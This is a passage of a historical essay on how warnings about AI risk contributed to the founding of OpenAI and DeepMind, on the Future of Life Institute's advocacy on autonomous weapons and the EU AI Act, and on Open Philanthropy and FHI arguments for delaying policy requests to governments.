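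The letter seems never to have appeared. OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, and Musk and Altman did not mention the letter in the opening paragraphs they drafted for the announcement or in their published emails from the following months. FLI's open letter on AI research, which Musk signed, was a different document, published in January 2015, five months before Altman proposed to wait.

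Altman and Musk, both well connected, were preparing a request to government and decided to hold it back. Altman expected the letter to go down better if it came from people who were building AI. Their reasons differed from those of the AI risk community, and Altman did not mention an arms race between states, a backlash or bad law. He may also have worried about recruitment. Musk wrote in December that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented researchers, and a call to regulate their work might have put some of them off, though no email gives that as a reason. By his own account, Musk privately urged President Obama to regulate AI that same year.

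Musk gave a more personal account at the trial in 2026, testifying that OpenAI essentially happened because of an argument with Page, who called him a "specieist" for putting the survival of humanity above that of AI (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk's complaint dates the remark to 2013, but Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two guests, place it at his birthday party in July 2015. If it happened in July 2015, it cannot have given Altman the idea for the lab, because he had proposed it in May. It could still have made Musk more determined, and he had dinner with Altman and several researchers a few weeks after the party.

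DeepMind's new ethics board held its first meeting on 14 August 2015 in a conference room at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk attended, as did the investor Reid Hoffman, who also became involved in OpenAI. *Book review* quotes a passage in which Mallaby writes that the two men listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. Hassabis felt cheated, but the emails show that Musk had agreed to the plan for a rival seven weeks before the meeting. He then sat on the board that was supposed to keep DeepMind safe.

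### Fear and the wish for control

Altman's reasoning in May 2015 shows how a warning about AI can lead someone to build it. The listener accepts that AI will be extremely powerful and dangerous, but also believes that nobody can prevent it and that he would be more careful than whoever is ahead. He concludes that he should build it first, and that the greater the danger, the more urgent this is. His rivals can reason the same way about him. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, each new builder adds a team and probably increases the enmity between teams.

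This explanation assumes that the founders meant what they said about the danger. Musk's lawsuit, which reached a jury in April 2026, put many of their private papers on the record, and these are better evidence of what they believed than anything they have said since. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists a November 2015 email in which Musk explained why he would give time to OpenAI at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a September 2017 call in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that its mission could be to "minimize ex risk by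 building friendly AGI", which is almost MIRI's vocabulary. None of them was writing for the public, so it is hard to conclude from these papers that they invented the fear for recruiting or fundraising.

The same papers also show the founders' ambition. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over a for-profit company, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he said this would change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever replied that since Musk feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", it was a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk himself could become a dictator. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. In his private notes that November, Brockman wondered why Musk wouldn't put more of his own money into OpenAI if he thought AGI was about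 to change everything. OpenAI and Altman have since said that Musk wanted full control. As defendants they had an obvious interest in saying so, but Musk's own email largely supports their claim.

The court dismissed Musk's claims without settling any of this. In May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its verdict.

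Judging by these documents, the founders most feared that the wrong person would control AI, whereas MIRI and FHI had mainly warned that nobody might be able to control it. A second laboratory is a sensible remedy if the problem is that Page or Hassabis will rule the world, but it makes things worse if the problem is that a hurried team will build something it can't correct. Musk and Altman had taken the part of the warning about power more to heart than the part about losing control.

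### The critics of 2015 and 2017

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many people in the AI risk community read, made this objection within a week of OpenAI's launch. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) noted that Musk and Altman kept discussing who would "use" a superhuman AI, as if it were a household appliance. He thought we had no right to expect that anyone would have usable control over the first superintelligence.

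Alexander described a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves years. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give her a lead she could use for safety work. But OpenAI had promised to make its work freely available, so Dr. Amoral could download whatever Dr. Good discovered and switch it on while she was still testing. The most careless person in the world would then determine how fast AI advanced. Alexander accepted that openness would be reasonable if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, but he thought AI was more likely to go from below human level to far above it very quickly. People who knew the field had told him that competition was already increasing, and OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation"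 by people who no longer expected anyone to cooperate.

In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to other founders of OpenAI. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The exchange addressed Alexander's complaint about openness, at least in private, but not his complaint that OpenAI had added another team to the race.

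Hoffman took up that complaint in 2017. He thought DeepMind had once had a comfortable lead and could have slowed down to check its work. In his view, OpenAI took that freedom away by becoming a credible competitor, and so made DeepMind more dangerous. In his account, good people had issued a warning, other good people had listened and given money, and the money had made the problem worse. He had spoken to many people about OpenAI and found nobody who would say that they personally thought it had been a good idea as originally conceived.

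Several readers replied under his essay that he had misdescribed the industry. One pointed out that Google Brain and the AI laboratories of Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all older than OpenAI, so it made little sense to speak of a race between two teams. Another, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was under way but thought OpenAI had played a tiny part in it compared with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. The match had deeply impressed scientists and officials in East Asia. If Schreiber was right, a demonstration of AI's abilities did more to start a race than any warning about AI.

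### Would the laboratories have existed anyway?

This help would have been hard for DeepMind to replace in 2010, when few investors were interested in AI, let alone AGI. Thiel liked the idea partly because it was so unfashionable. That changed in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two students showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million. Hinton responded by holding an auction, which he stopped at $44 million so that the three could work for Google. By the end of that year, Thiel considered DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream to invest in further.

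Without Yudkowsky's introduction, Hassabis and Legg would probably have found funding a few years later or gone to work for one of the large companies. The introduction gave them a head start and let them build a laboratory with AGI as its declared aim. It probably made little difference to whether companies would spend heavily on neural networks, since Hinton's results had independently prompted that spending.

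The case that warnings created OpenAI is stronger. OpenAI had no product and no prospect of profit at first, and Musk and Altman said they started it because AI was dangerous in Google's hands. Altman later credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start it, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Sutskever and the other researchers could have earned more elsewhere, and without OpenAI most of them would presumably have worked at Google, Facebook or a university. OpenAI's founding may have made a large difference in the long run. Mallaby argues that the success of ChatGPT in 2022 destroyed the incentives that had led AI companies to release their models gradually and cautiously. He still leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, though his reviewer does not share that view.

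Any assessment of these warnings should count the safety work they prompted as well as the two laboratories. Tallinn invested in DeepMind, but he also helped to found CSER and FLI. Musk paid for FLI's first research grants in the year he co-founded OpenAI. Without the warnings, there might have been less competition in AI, but there would certainly have been much less research into making it safe. It's difficult to say which effect was larger.

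### From founders to governments

If Musk and Altman reacted to the danger of AI by building it, a president might do the same with far more money. The founders' own papers offer some support for this. In July 2017 Musk wrote to Brockman and Sutskever that China "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed, and sketched a future in which OpenAI would be a non-profit until the end of 2017, a company from 2018 and, at a later date marked with question marks, a "government project". They moved easily from fearing a rival company to fearing a rival nation, as the cadets at West Point had.

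A government, however, has choices that the founders did not. Altman began from the judgement that nobody could stop AI, which is a natural view for a private citizen, who can build a laboratory, pay for research or write a letter. A government can also license laboratories, inspect them, limit what they do and negotiate with other governments, so it has much less reason to think that AI is unstoppable and that building it is therefore unavoidable. The American government of 2015 also had no leading foreign laboratory to fear as Musk feared Google, because the leading company was American.

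The founders were also not typical of the people who heard the warnings. Thousands of people read *Superintelligence*, and a handful started laboratories. That took only a few people with money, confidence and a taste for large projects, and such people are common in Silicon Valley. This resembles the unilateralist's curse. Only a few governments could have afforded a serious AGI project in 2015, and in each of them supporters would have had to persuade ministers and sceptical advisers and secure a budget. But a single government could have started a race. In the one case Musk reports, he says Obama understood the danger, but this led to neither the regulation that people hoped for nor the US government AGI project that they feared.

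The founding of the two laboratories is therefore only a moderately strong argument for silence towards governments, and few people seem to have used it that way at the time. Alexander objected to openness and competition, and his argument relied on the government to break up or regulate any company that tried to monopolise AI. Hoffman came closest to blaming the warnings themselves, but he was concerned with where donors' money had gone and did not suggest keeping anything from officials. The broader lesson comes largely from hindsight. When Metz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the people most worried about AI were among those most determined to build it, ChatGPT had already made this obvious, and they too were writing about companies rather than governments.

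OpenAI was also founded too late to explain why AI risk researchers held back from engaging governments in earlier years. Its founding could have influenced the community from 2016 onwards, but anyone who had learned from it that warning people about AI leads some of them to build it had more reason to avoid technology founders than ministers. Yet in 2017 the community's main funder, Open Philanthropy, made what Hoffman described as its largest grant to date to OpenAI, in return for a seat on the board.

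## The Future of Life Institute's public advocacy, 2014 to 2022

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was the main exception to the AI risk community's restraint, but it seldom asked governments to act on catastrophic risk. In January 2015, eleven months before OpenAI launched, it organised a conference in Puerto Rico that Musk, Sutskever and the three founders of DeepMind attended. By the end of 2022 it had also circulated open letters, released a film, advised the United Nations and lobbied in Washington and Brussels. It mostly asked for research, a ban on certain weapons and safer products. It did name catastrophic risk in a set of principles in 2017, but these were addressed mainly to scientists.

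### A request for research, 2015

The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference wanted to identify research that would help people enjoy the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls", according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). They kept journalists out, and participants needed permission to repeat what others had said. One session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", dealt with the community's central fear. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, and Yudkowsky and Legg sat on the panel. The last morning was about law, but mostly covered questions such as who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. The programme lists speakers from universities and companies but none from a government.

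FLI published an open letter on 11 January 2015, which a journal later printed as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). The signatories called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely" and asked for more of it. The letter did not mention extinction, although a longer accompanying research agenda discussed how to keep control of superintelligent machines. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 early signatories, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, DeepMind's three founders and the president of the main American association of AI researchers. Their support made a subject that many practitioners had derided much more respectable, and the letter's mild wording probably made this possible. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed coverage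 by thirteen news outlets, including the BBC.

Four days later Musk announced a $10 million gift to FLI for research grants. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, he said he had signed the letter because "AI safety is important". FLI gave $7 million to 37 projects that year, according to Longterm Wiki. The money helped to turn AI safety into an academic field, but neither the letter nor the grants programme included any request to officials.

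### The campaign against autonomous weapons

FLI's second open letter, in July 2015, called for a ban, which only governments could impose, on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it. They feared that an arms race would make such weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles. In November 2017 FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners showed to diplomats in Geneva. In the film, palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them with a small explosive charge. The victims include politicians and students. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, then asks viewers to help stop these weapons.

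Neither the letter nor the film was about losing control of AGI. Some people complained that *Slaughterbots* distracted the public from the real danger, AI systems that improve themselves without limit. The paper *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* considered this complaint and concluded that drone swarms alone were unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Conditions that could make them a global catastrophic risk included slow progress towards AGI, drones costing less than a dollar each, and defences that lagged behind.

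Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) reported that United Nations talks had failed that December to produce a ban on autonomous weapons, although such weapons might already have killed people in Libya's civil war. FLI's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* mentions a more recent forum in New York, which FLI co-sponsored, where ministers were still calling for treaty negotiations to begin.

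### Practice for AGI or wasted goodwill?

Parts of the effective altruism movement doubted that this campaign was worth the effort. Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, answered them in November 2020 in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He wrote that he had not seen the case against working on the issue "in any detail or in writing", and that he and FLI had only gathered a strong impression of scepticism. If he was right, some of the community's reluctance spread through conversation, which makes it hard to document.

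Aguirre's main argument was that governing autonomous weapons would be a "dry-run" for governing AGI. Both problems involve a race, secrecy and machines whose behaviour people can't fully predict, and both may require rival militaries to cooperate. Civilian bodies that worked on AI, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), left out military questions to make agreement easier, so they gave nobody practice at the hardest part. An agreement on autonomous weapons also looked the easiest to win, since few companies yet made money from them and the public disliked them. In one European poll, 73% of people supported a treaty, though Stop Killer Robots had commissioned the poll.

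He also argued that small armed drones could be weapons of mass destruction, which he defined as weapons that let one person kill many people without an army or a similar organisation. If each drone costs $100 and half of them fail, each death costs $200, or $400 if delivery doubles the cost. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, and developing the weapon would cost far less than the billions a nuclear programme requires.

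His largest numbers concerned nuclear war. He cited estimates of between about 0.5% and 20% for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers in the next few decades, and assumed that it would kill between 1 and 7 billion people in its first year. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, for example from 0.5% to 0.55%, expected deaths would rise by 500,000 on the lowest assumptions and roughly 150 million on the highest. He did not show that the increase would be a tenth, but he explained why the chance might rise. Commanders want their weapons to be predictable, but when autonomous weapons fight each other, an enemy can exploit anything predictable about them. Each side therefore has a reason to build machines that react unpredictably and too fast for people to intervene.

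In a footnote, Aguirre described a "more pernicious" argument he had heard, that campaigning against these weapons would antagonise the American military and government and make the community lose its influence on other matters. He called this "terribly misguided". He thought a treaty would make the United States safer, and that military planners might be failing to see this because AI experts were not advising them. He added that the government and the armed forces contain many people with different interests, so offending some officials would not necessarily alienate all of them. Aguirre did not name anyone who held this view, so his footnote is only second-hand evidence that people held it and does not show how common it was.

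Some sceptics did write down their objections in the discussion under the post. One, whom Aguirre addresses as Ben, expected that a treaty would improve neither the military use of AI nor the development of AGI, and feared that it would use up the goodwill of countries and companies towards global regulation. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first powerful AGI would come from attempts to do science or create profitable services, and didn't see how a treaty about warfare would help with that. He also doubted that requiring a human in the loop would achieve much if the human was "a guy sitting in an office" who pressed a button to confirm each decision. In his view, FLI should have written a workable proposal before it started campaigning.

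Aguirre accepted that work on weapons would matter less if private companies developed AGI, but thought it was sensible to prepare for several possibilities. He doubted that goodwill runs out in this way, and suspected that each international agreement makes the next one easier.

A second reader, Oliver, objected to the campaigning itself. He thought most regulation does more harm than good and that FLI was lobbying for new rules without asking when they might backfire. Its viral videos and strong rhetoric reminded him of the environmental movement, which he blamed for a lot of economic damage. He also argued that if people in the alignment field seemed untrustworthy on weapons, they would find it harder to win support for laws that mattered more.

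Aguirre replied that having no treaty is also a policy, because armed forces will follow some rule about these weapons in any case. He compared a ban to the convention on biological weapons and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which he thought had been almost entirely good. But Oliver had once looked into the space treaty for FHI and came away thinking nobody knew what it meant. He believed it now hindered industry in space. Another participant blamed governments for failing to update it. They were disagreeing about lock-in, the danger that an early law or policy becomes hard to reverse even if it proves mistaken.

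Commercial companies have led the development of advanced AI since then, which supports Ben's doubt about weapons treaties as a rehearsal. There is less evidence for the fear of losing goodwill. FLI had campaigned against autonomous weapons for six years when it began working on the EU's AI Act, and European governments still moved some way towards its position. But that is little evidence of how American defence officials would react, and they were the people the sceptics were afraid of offending.

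### Principles for scientists, California and the United Nations

In January 2017 FLI held another conference, at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles for AI. One is that people should plan for and reduce the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Others are that developers should not cut corners on safety and that systems able to improve themselves should be strictly controlled. More than 5,700 people signed the principles, according to Longterm Wiki. When FLI polled AI researchers, the most popular principle was the eighteenth, that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. The principles are the plainest warning in FLI's early work, but they mainly concern researchers and developers and don't assign governments any particular task.

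California's legislature endorsed all 23 Asilomar principles in August 2018 through ACR 215, a resolution introduced by the Republican assemblyman Kevin Kiley. It had thus formally supported a text on existential risk from AI more than five years before the Bletchley declaration, which counts against the idea that politicians would inevitably have laughed at the subject. But supporting the resolution was easy, since it only expressed an opinion and created no agency, duty or budget. A legislator could also have voted for it because of the principles on privacy and shared prosperity, without giving much thought to extinction.

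FLI's work with the United Nations focused more on accountability than on catastrophic risk. In 2019, a panel on digital cooperation set up by Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that people be accountable for what AI systems do and that machines not make life-and-death decisions. *FLI Position Paper on the OECD Survey to classify AI systems* (2022) notes that FLI became the "civil society champion" of the work on AI, alongside the governments of France and Finland. Through this role, FLI took part in consultations among governments, and the recommendation on life-and-death decisions fit its weapons campaign. Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020 as part of the same effort, but the United Nations did not set one up until October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT.

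### Staff and lobbying money

FLI did most of this with very few people. Until 2021 it was a "largely volunteer-run organization with a bare handful of staff", according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2023). After Buterin's gift arrived in 2021, FLI hired staff and started new programmes, including one worth $25 million in grants. By 2024 it was spending $17.4 million a year, according to Longterm Wiki.

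FLI spent little on lobbying in Washington, where it hired the law firm Dentons. Its declared payments totaled about $450,000 through March 2026, according to Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying records. The total before 2023 must therefore have been lower, at less than a tenth of 1% of the value of Buterin's gift. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists four lobbyists and connects their work in 2021 and 2022 mostly with annual spending bills and versions of the United States Innovation and Competition Act, a large package to help American industry and science compete with China. The titles don't show what FLI wanted from each bill, but none of the bills was about the dangers of advanced AI.

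Some of those spending bills funded the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards body, which began work in 2021 on a framework for managing the risks of AI. FLI submitted comments. NIST published the framework, which is voluntary, in January 2023. In one passage, NIST says that if "catastrophic risks are present", developers should stop work on a system until they can manage those risks. Many organisations had commented on the drafts, and it is unclear whether FLI influenced that passage.

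No equivalent figure is available for Brussels because the EU's register no longer requires non-governmental organisations to declare their lobbying spending, according to LobbyFacts. FLI also joined the German parliament's lobbying register on 31 January 2022, when the register was a month old, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

### General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

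FLI's most detailed request to any government before 2023 concerned the EU's AI Act. The European Commission drafts most EU laws. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament then amend the draft and negotiate a final text. The Commission's draft of April 2021 set rules for AI systems according to their intended purpose. A system for screening job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk and had to meet a list of requirements. But a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 has no single intended purpose. The draft therefore "effectively exempted" the developers of such models from several requirements, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*. Those requirements would instead apply to the company that turned the model into a recruitment tool.

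FLI objected within four months. *Literature note on Future of Life*, a summary of its August 2021 position paper, reports that FLI wanted developers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuse. It also wanted the law to cover harm to society as a whole, such as the effect of targeted advertising on elections. In March 2022 FLI's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* turned this into proposed legal text. The original developer would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other requirements for high-risk systems "to the fullest extent possible". The developer would also have to check regularly for new risks and pass an assessment involving an independent body before selling the system.

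FLI justified this with arguments that EU policymakers already accepted. Researchers had found that one general-purpose system was biased against Muslims, and FLI argued that a flaw like this could spread to hundreds of products. It also argued that small European companies would struggle to fix problems in systems that mostly came from the United States. FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a revised version of the proposal, repeated a warning from the Dutch organisation ALLAI that leaving these systems out could put Europe at a disadvantage to the United States or China. This appeal to competition might have troubled people worried about race dynamics. FLI came closest to the community's deeper concern in the March paper, which noted that GPT-3 had unexpectedly become able to do arithmetic once it grew large enough. FLI expected larger systems to acquire other "unexpected and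 potentially risky" abilities. Neither paper mentioned extinction or the loss of human control.

FLI may have left catastrophe out of its proposals for the Act for tactical reasons. The Act's stated aims were to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to keep the single market working, so an amendment had to be justified in those terms. FLI was not hiding its views, since it had publicly named existential risk in the Asilomar principles. But a minister who read only the proposals would not have learned that FLI existed because of concern about catastrophe.

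The Council first moved in the opposite direction. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired its meetings, proposed keeping general-purpose systems outside the law until someone gave them a specific purpose. Whoever did so would become responsible, according to the Council of the EU's progress report (2021). In May 2022 France, the next chair, deleted this provision and extended the draft to general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records. The Council's final version kept general-purpose AI in the law. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) left a later legal act to specify how the requirements applied, after a consultation and an impact assessment, and said that the member states would "keep the final say".

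| | Commission, April 2021 | FLI, March 2022 | Council, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of general-purpose AI | No separate rules | A definition and three new articles | A definition and a new title |
| Who is responsible | Mainly the company that gives the system a high-risk purpose | The original developer, and sometimes companies that adapt the system | The developer, if others may use the system for a high-risk purpose |
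| What they must do | Depends on the intended purpose | Meet some high-risk requirements in full and the rest as far as possible, and watch for misuse and new risks | Meet certain high-risk requirements, in a form that a later act would settle |
| When the duties start | With the Act | With the Act | After the later act |

Many others took similar positions to FLI. The German conservative Axel Voss had suggested a version of FLI's definition in the European Parliament, and ALLAI also wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC agreed with FLI that the list of high-risk uses should be easier to extend, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch wanted more transparency. In June 2022 Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of FLI argued in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* that the Slovenian text did not deal with the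 harms. That October ten civil society groups, including the digital rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, called for duties on developers in an open letter that FLI published, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). Researchers connected with CSER had also sent comments to the Commission (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). Industry was less happy, and Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that the Council was leaving officials to decide the central question of what developers must do.

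FLI's influence is difficult to isolate. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) shows that the Slovenian proposal of November 2021 already listed the functions of general-purpose AI, from image and speech recognition to translation. FLI probably took its own list from there, so the list's similarity to the one in the Council's final definition is weak evidence that the Council copied FLI. The Council's final text differed from the Slovenian one in who had to comply. FLI had been asking for that change since August 2021, but so had others, and several member states had also sent in suggestions. FLI can reasonably claim to have contributed, with a small staff.

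The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Council's text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. All 27 governments had therefore accepted that the law should cover general-purpose AI before most of their voters had used it. This is good evidence that outsiders could interest governments in the most advanced AI systems before 2023, provided they presented the problem as one of product safety.

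The agreement did much less about catastrophic risk. The Council excluded all military and defence uses, as Aguirre had said civilian institutions tend to do. It also excluded "any research and development activity" on AI. Under the Council's text, a company could have built and tested an AGI in its own laboratory without having to assess its risks until it prepared to put the system on the market.

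## Open Philanthropy and FHI researchers make the case for waiting, 2015 to 2017

Between 2015 and 2017, while FLI was campaigning against autonomous weapons, people at Open Philanthropy and FHI argued in essays, talks and forum posts that it was too early to press governments about AI. Their audience was mostly the effective altruism movement. They expected governments to matter a great deal eventually, but thought nobody yet knew what to ask for and that a mistaken request could do lasting harm. Their writings are the best direct evidence that restraint was deliberate, because they gave their reasons at the time.

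### The main funder's view of regulation

In 2015 Open Philanthropy was still deciding how much to do about AI. Its staff asked in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the write-up of a brief first investigation, whether supporting the field might lead to unwarranted regulation. They thought the risks and the policy options were both poorly understood, and that "advocating for regulation would be premature".

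Open Philanthropy nevertheless guessed that funding the field would make bad regulation less likely. If people studied the options carefully, governments would be more likely to regulate only when they needed to. Governments might also regulate AI whatever donors did, in which case earlier study could improve the rules. Technical research seemed the safest thing to fund, because politicians who saw computer scientists taking the dangers seriously might see less need to step in. Open Philanthropy counted this as an advantage, though someone who wanted governments to act would have seen it as a drawback.

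In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, announced in the essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority for the organization. His impression was that government regulation of AI at that time would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive". It could slow down systems that were doing a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad.

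He gave no example of a field that regulation had driven away, and the danger depends on the kind of rule. Laboratories have a reason to move if a rule limits what they may build, but much less reason if it limits what anyone may sell in a large market, since it still applies to foreign companies that want to sell there. The European Union later took the second approach in its AI Act.

Karnofsky was also wary of Open Philanthropy funding people to work on what he called misuse risks, such as a dictator or terrorist using powerful AI. He worried that grantees would have a reason to attract as much attention as possible to their subject, and that the attention could bring on premature regulation. Even well-meaning experts would have this incentive, since an unknown think tank will struggle to win its next grant.

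By 2016 Karnofsky believed that AI risk had received enough attention, some of it exaggerated, to make premature regulation "already a live risk". He was therefore interested in funding institutions that could publicly analyse whether and when governments should intervene, even if they only argued against intervention for years to come. He named no institution, and he wanted honest analysis rather than a campaign against regulation. Still, anyone hoping for a grant to lobby would have noticed that the community's largest donor was saying openly that it might pay for arguments against government action and was nervous about paying for anything that might encourage it.

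Karnofsky thought little would be lost by waiting, partly because he expected many people to be intensely aware of the risks by the time transformative AI was very close. But he also wrote that a philanthropist should treat a 20-year horizon as urgent, because organisations and fields of research take so long to grow. He did not apply the same reasoning to laws and treaties, which can take just as long.

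### A "wide consensus" against proposals

Carrick Flynn (2017) stated the case for waiting most plainly in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, career advice posted in September 2017 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He was managing FHI's AI strategy programme and had been its main recruiter for over a year, but he stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. He reported "a wide consensus in the community", which he shared, that, apart from a few safe recommendations, it was important not to propose concrete policies prematurely.

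His examples show how little he thought anyone knew. They included whether patents and copyright in machine learning should be stronger or weaker, whether a country should have a national AI laboratory, whether governments should spend more on AI research, and whether a developer should be liable for an accident even without negligence. In an endnote he added that thoughtful people had given him tentative arguments that regulation, or drawing wide attention to AI's problems, might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be good. He found these ideas very counter-intuitive and said that nobody held them strongly. But people who take such arguments seriously can't be sure whether a successful campaign would help or harm, a difficulty known as sign uncertainty.

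Flynn thought the field first needed what he called disentanglement research, which turns vague and tangled questions into ones that ordinary researchers can study. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft, suggested the example of asking how advanced AI might plausibly arrive and which policies would help in each case. AI might improve steadily, as industrial machinery did, or jump suddenly from roughly its present level to far beyond human ability. Flynn expected policy recommendations to follow once researchers had sorted out such questions, and many people could then work on getting governments to adopt them. Until then, he advised most people to build their skills and get into influential positions.

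He thought there were three or perhaps four things that people could already recommend to governments:

1. Fund safety research.
2. Commit to the principle that AI should serve the common good.
3. Avoid arms races.
4. More tentatively, fund joint research projects between governments, based in relatively neutral countries, open to new members and strongly committed to the common good.

Even this list drew doubts from the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who told him that large new projects might leak information and make AI more political. Governments could instead subsidise existing developers that agreed to inspections, though Brundage saw disadvantages in that too.

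The list shows that advocates did have something to ask for in 2017. They could have campaigned for public funding for safety research, or for a joint declaration against an AI arms race, without going against the consensus that Flynn described. That consensus explains why they did not draft bills, but it can't by itself explain why they so rarely made these simpler requests.

Flynn was well placed to know what others thought. Twelve people commented on his drafts, including Karnofsky, Dafoe and Muehlhauser, and he added endnotes where reviewers disagreed with him. He recorded no disagreement about whether the consensus existed, though he warned readers not to treat the reviewers as endorsing the post. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", so it is evidence of his views in 2017, not his current ones.

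Zach Freitas-Groff, who was outside these organisations, had formed the same impression a month earlier. In August 2017 FLI published another letter about autonomous weapons, this time to United Nations diplomats. That day his blog post *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?* (2017) raised the question of whether public pressure might be needed to stop governments from settling for something too weak. A week later he summed up the replies in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*. He found that most people working on AI safety thought only research was useful for the time being and that "even outreach to elites should wait", which is a stricter rule than Flynn's.

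People had given him four reasons. Nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe, so there was little to ask for. Regulation could restrict ethical developers and leave the work to less ethical ones. The dangers lay almost entirely in the future, which made working on them like working on climate change in 1900. And it was unclear how harmful autonomous weapons would be. The comparison with 1900 is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, because few people in 1900 would have predicted a climate disaster by 1920.

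FHI's most senior researchers were no closer to concrete proposals. *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, an early version of a paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, set out general properties that a good policy should have if machines far more intelligent than people were on the way. Its abstract stated that developing policy options would require additional work. The later version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), tried to find properties that people with very different politics could accept. One is that everybody should share in the benefits. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear part of the risk of a disaster, so fairness requires that she receive something if all goes well. Two years after the first version, the paper still left concrete proposals to further research.

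The general advice to wait came from three separate fears: that warnings would set off races between states, that advocacy would provoke a backlash, and that early laws would lock in mistakes.

### Races between states

Daniel Dewey (2017), who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI, explained the fear of races in a talk. If most human influence over the world comes to depend on AI, whoever leads in AI could gain a great deal of power. He thought that when governments and companies "start noticing that this might happen", they might attack pre-emptively or begin to race. Racing would also make accidents more likely, for the reason given in FHI's race model. Dewey's account implies that a successful warning could do harm by making a government notice, though he did not say that anyone should hide the danger from governments. Flynn added that it is "much easier to start an arms race than to stop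 it".

At first the evidence was mostly reasoning. Open Philanthropy reported a concern raised by one of its scientific advisers, Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He suggested that an advanced AI system might improve or even automate a country's military operations. A rival that saw this coming could feel threatened before the system existed, which might upset the balance of nuclear deterrence. Amodei thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI.

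China published its national AI plan in July 2017, and on 1 September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The fear was therefore realistic in one respect, since heads of government could come to see AI as a source of national power.

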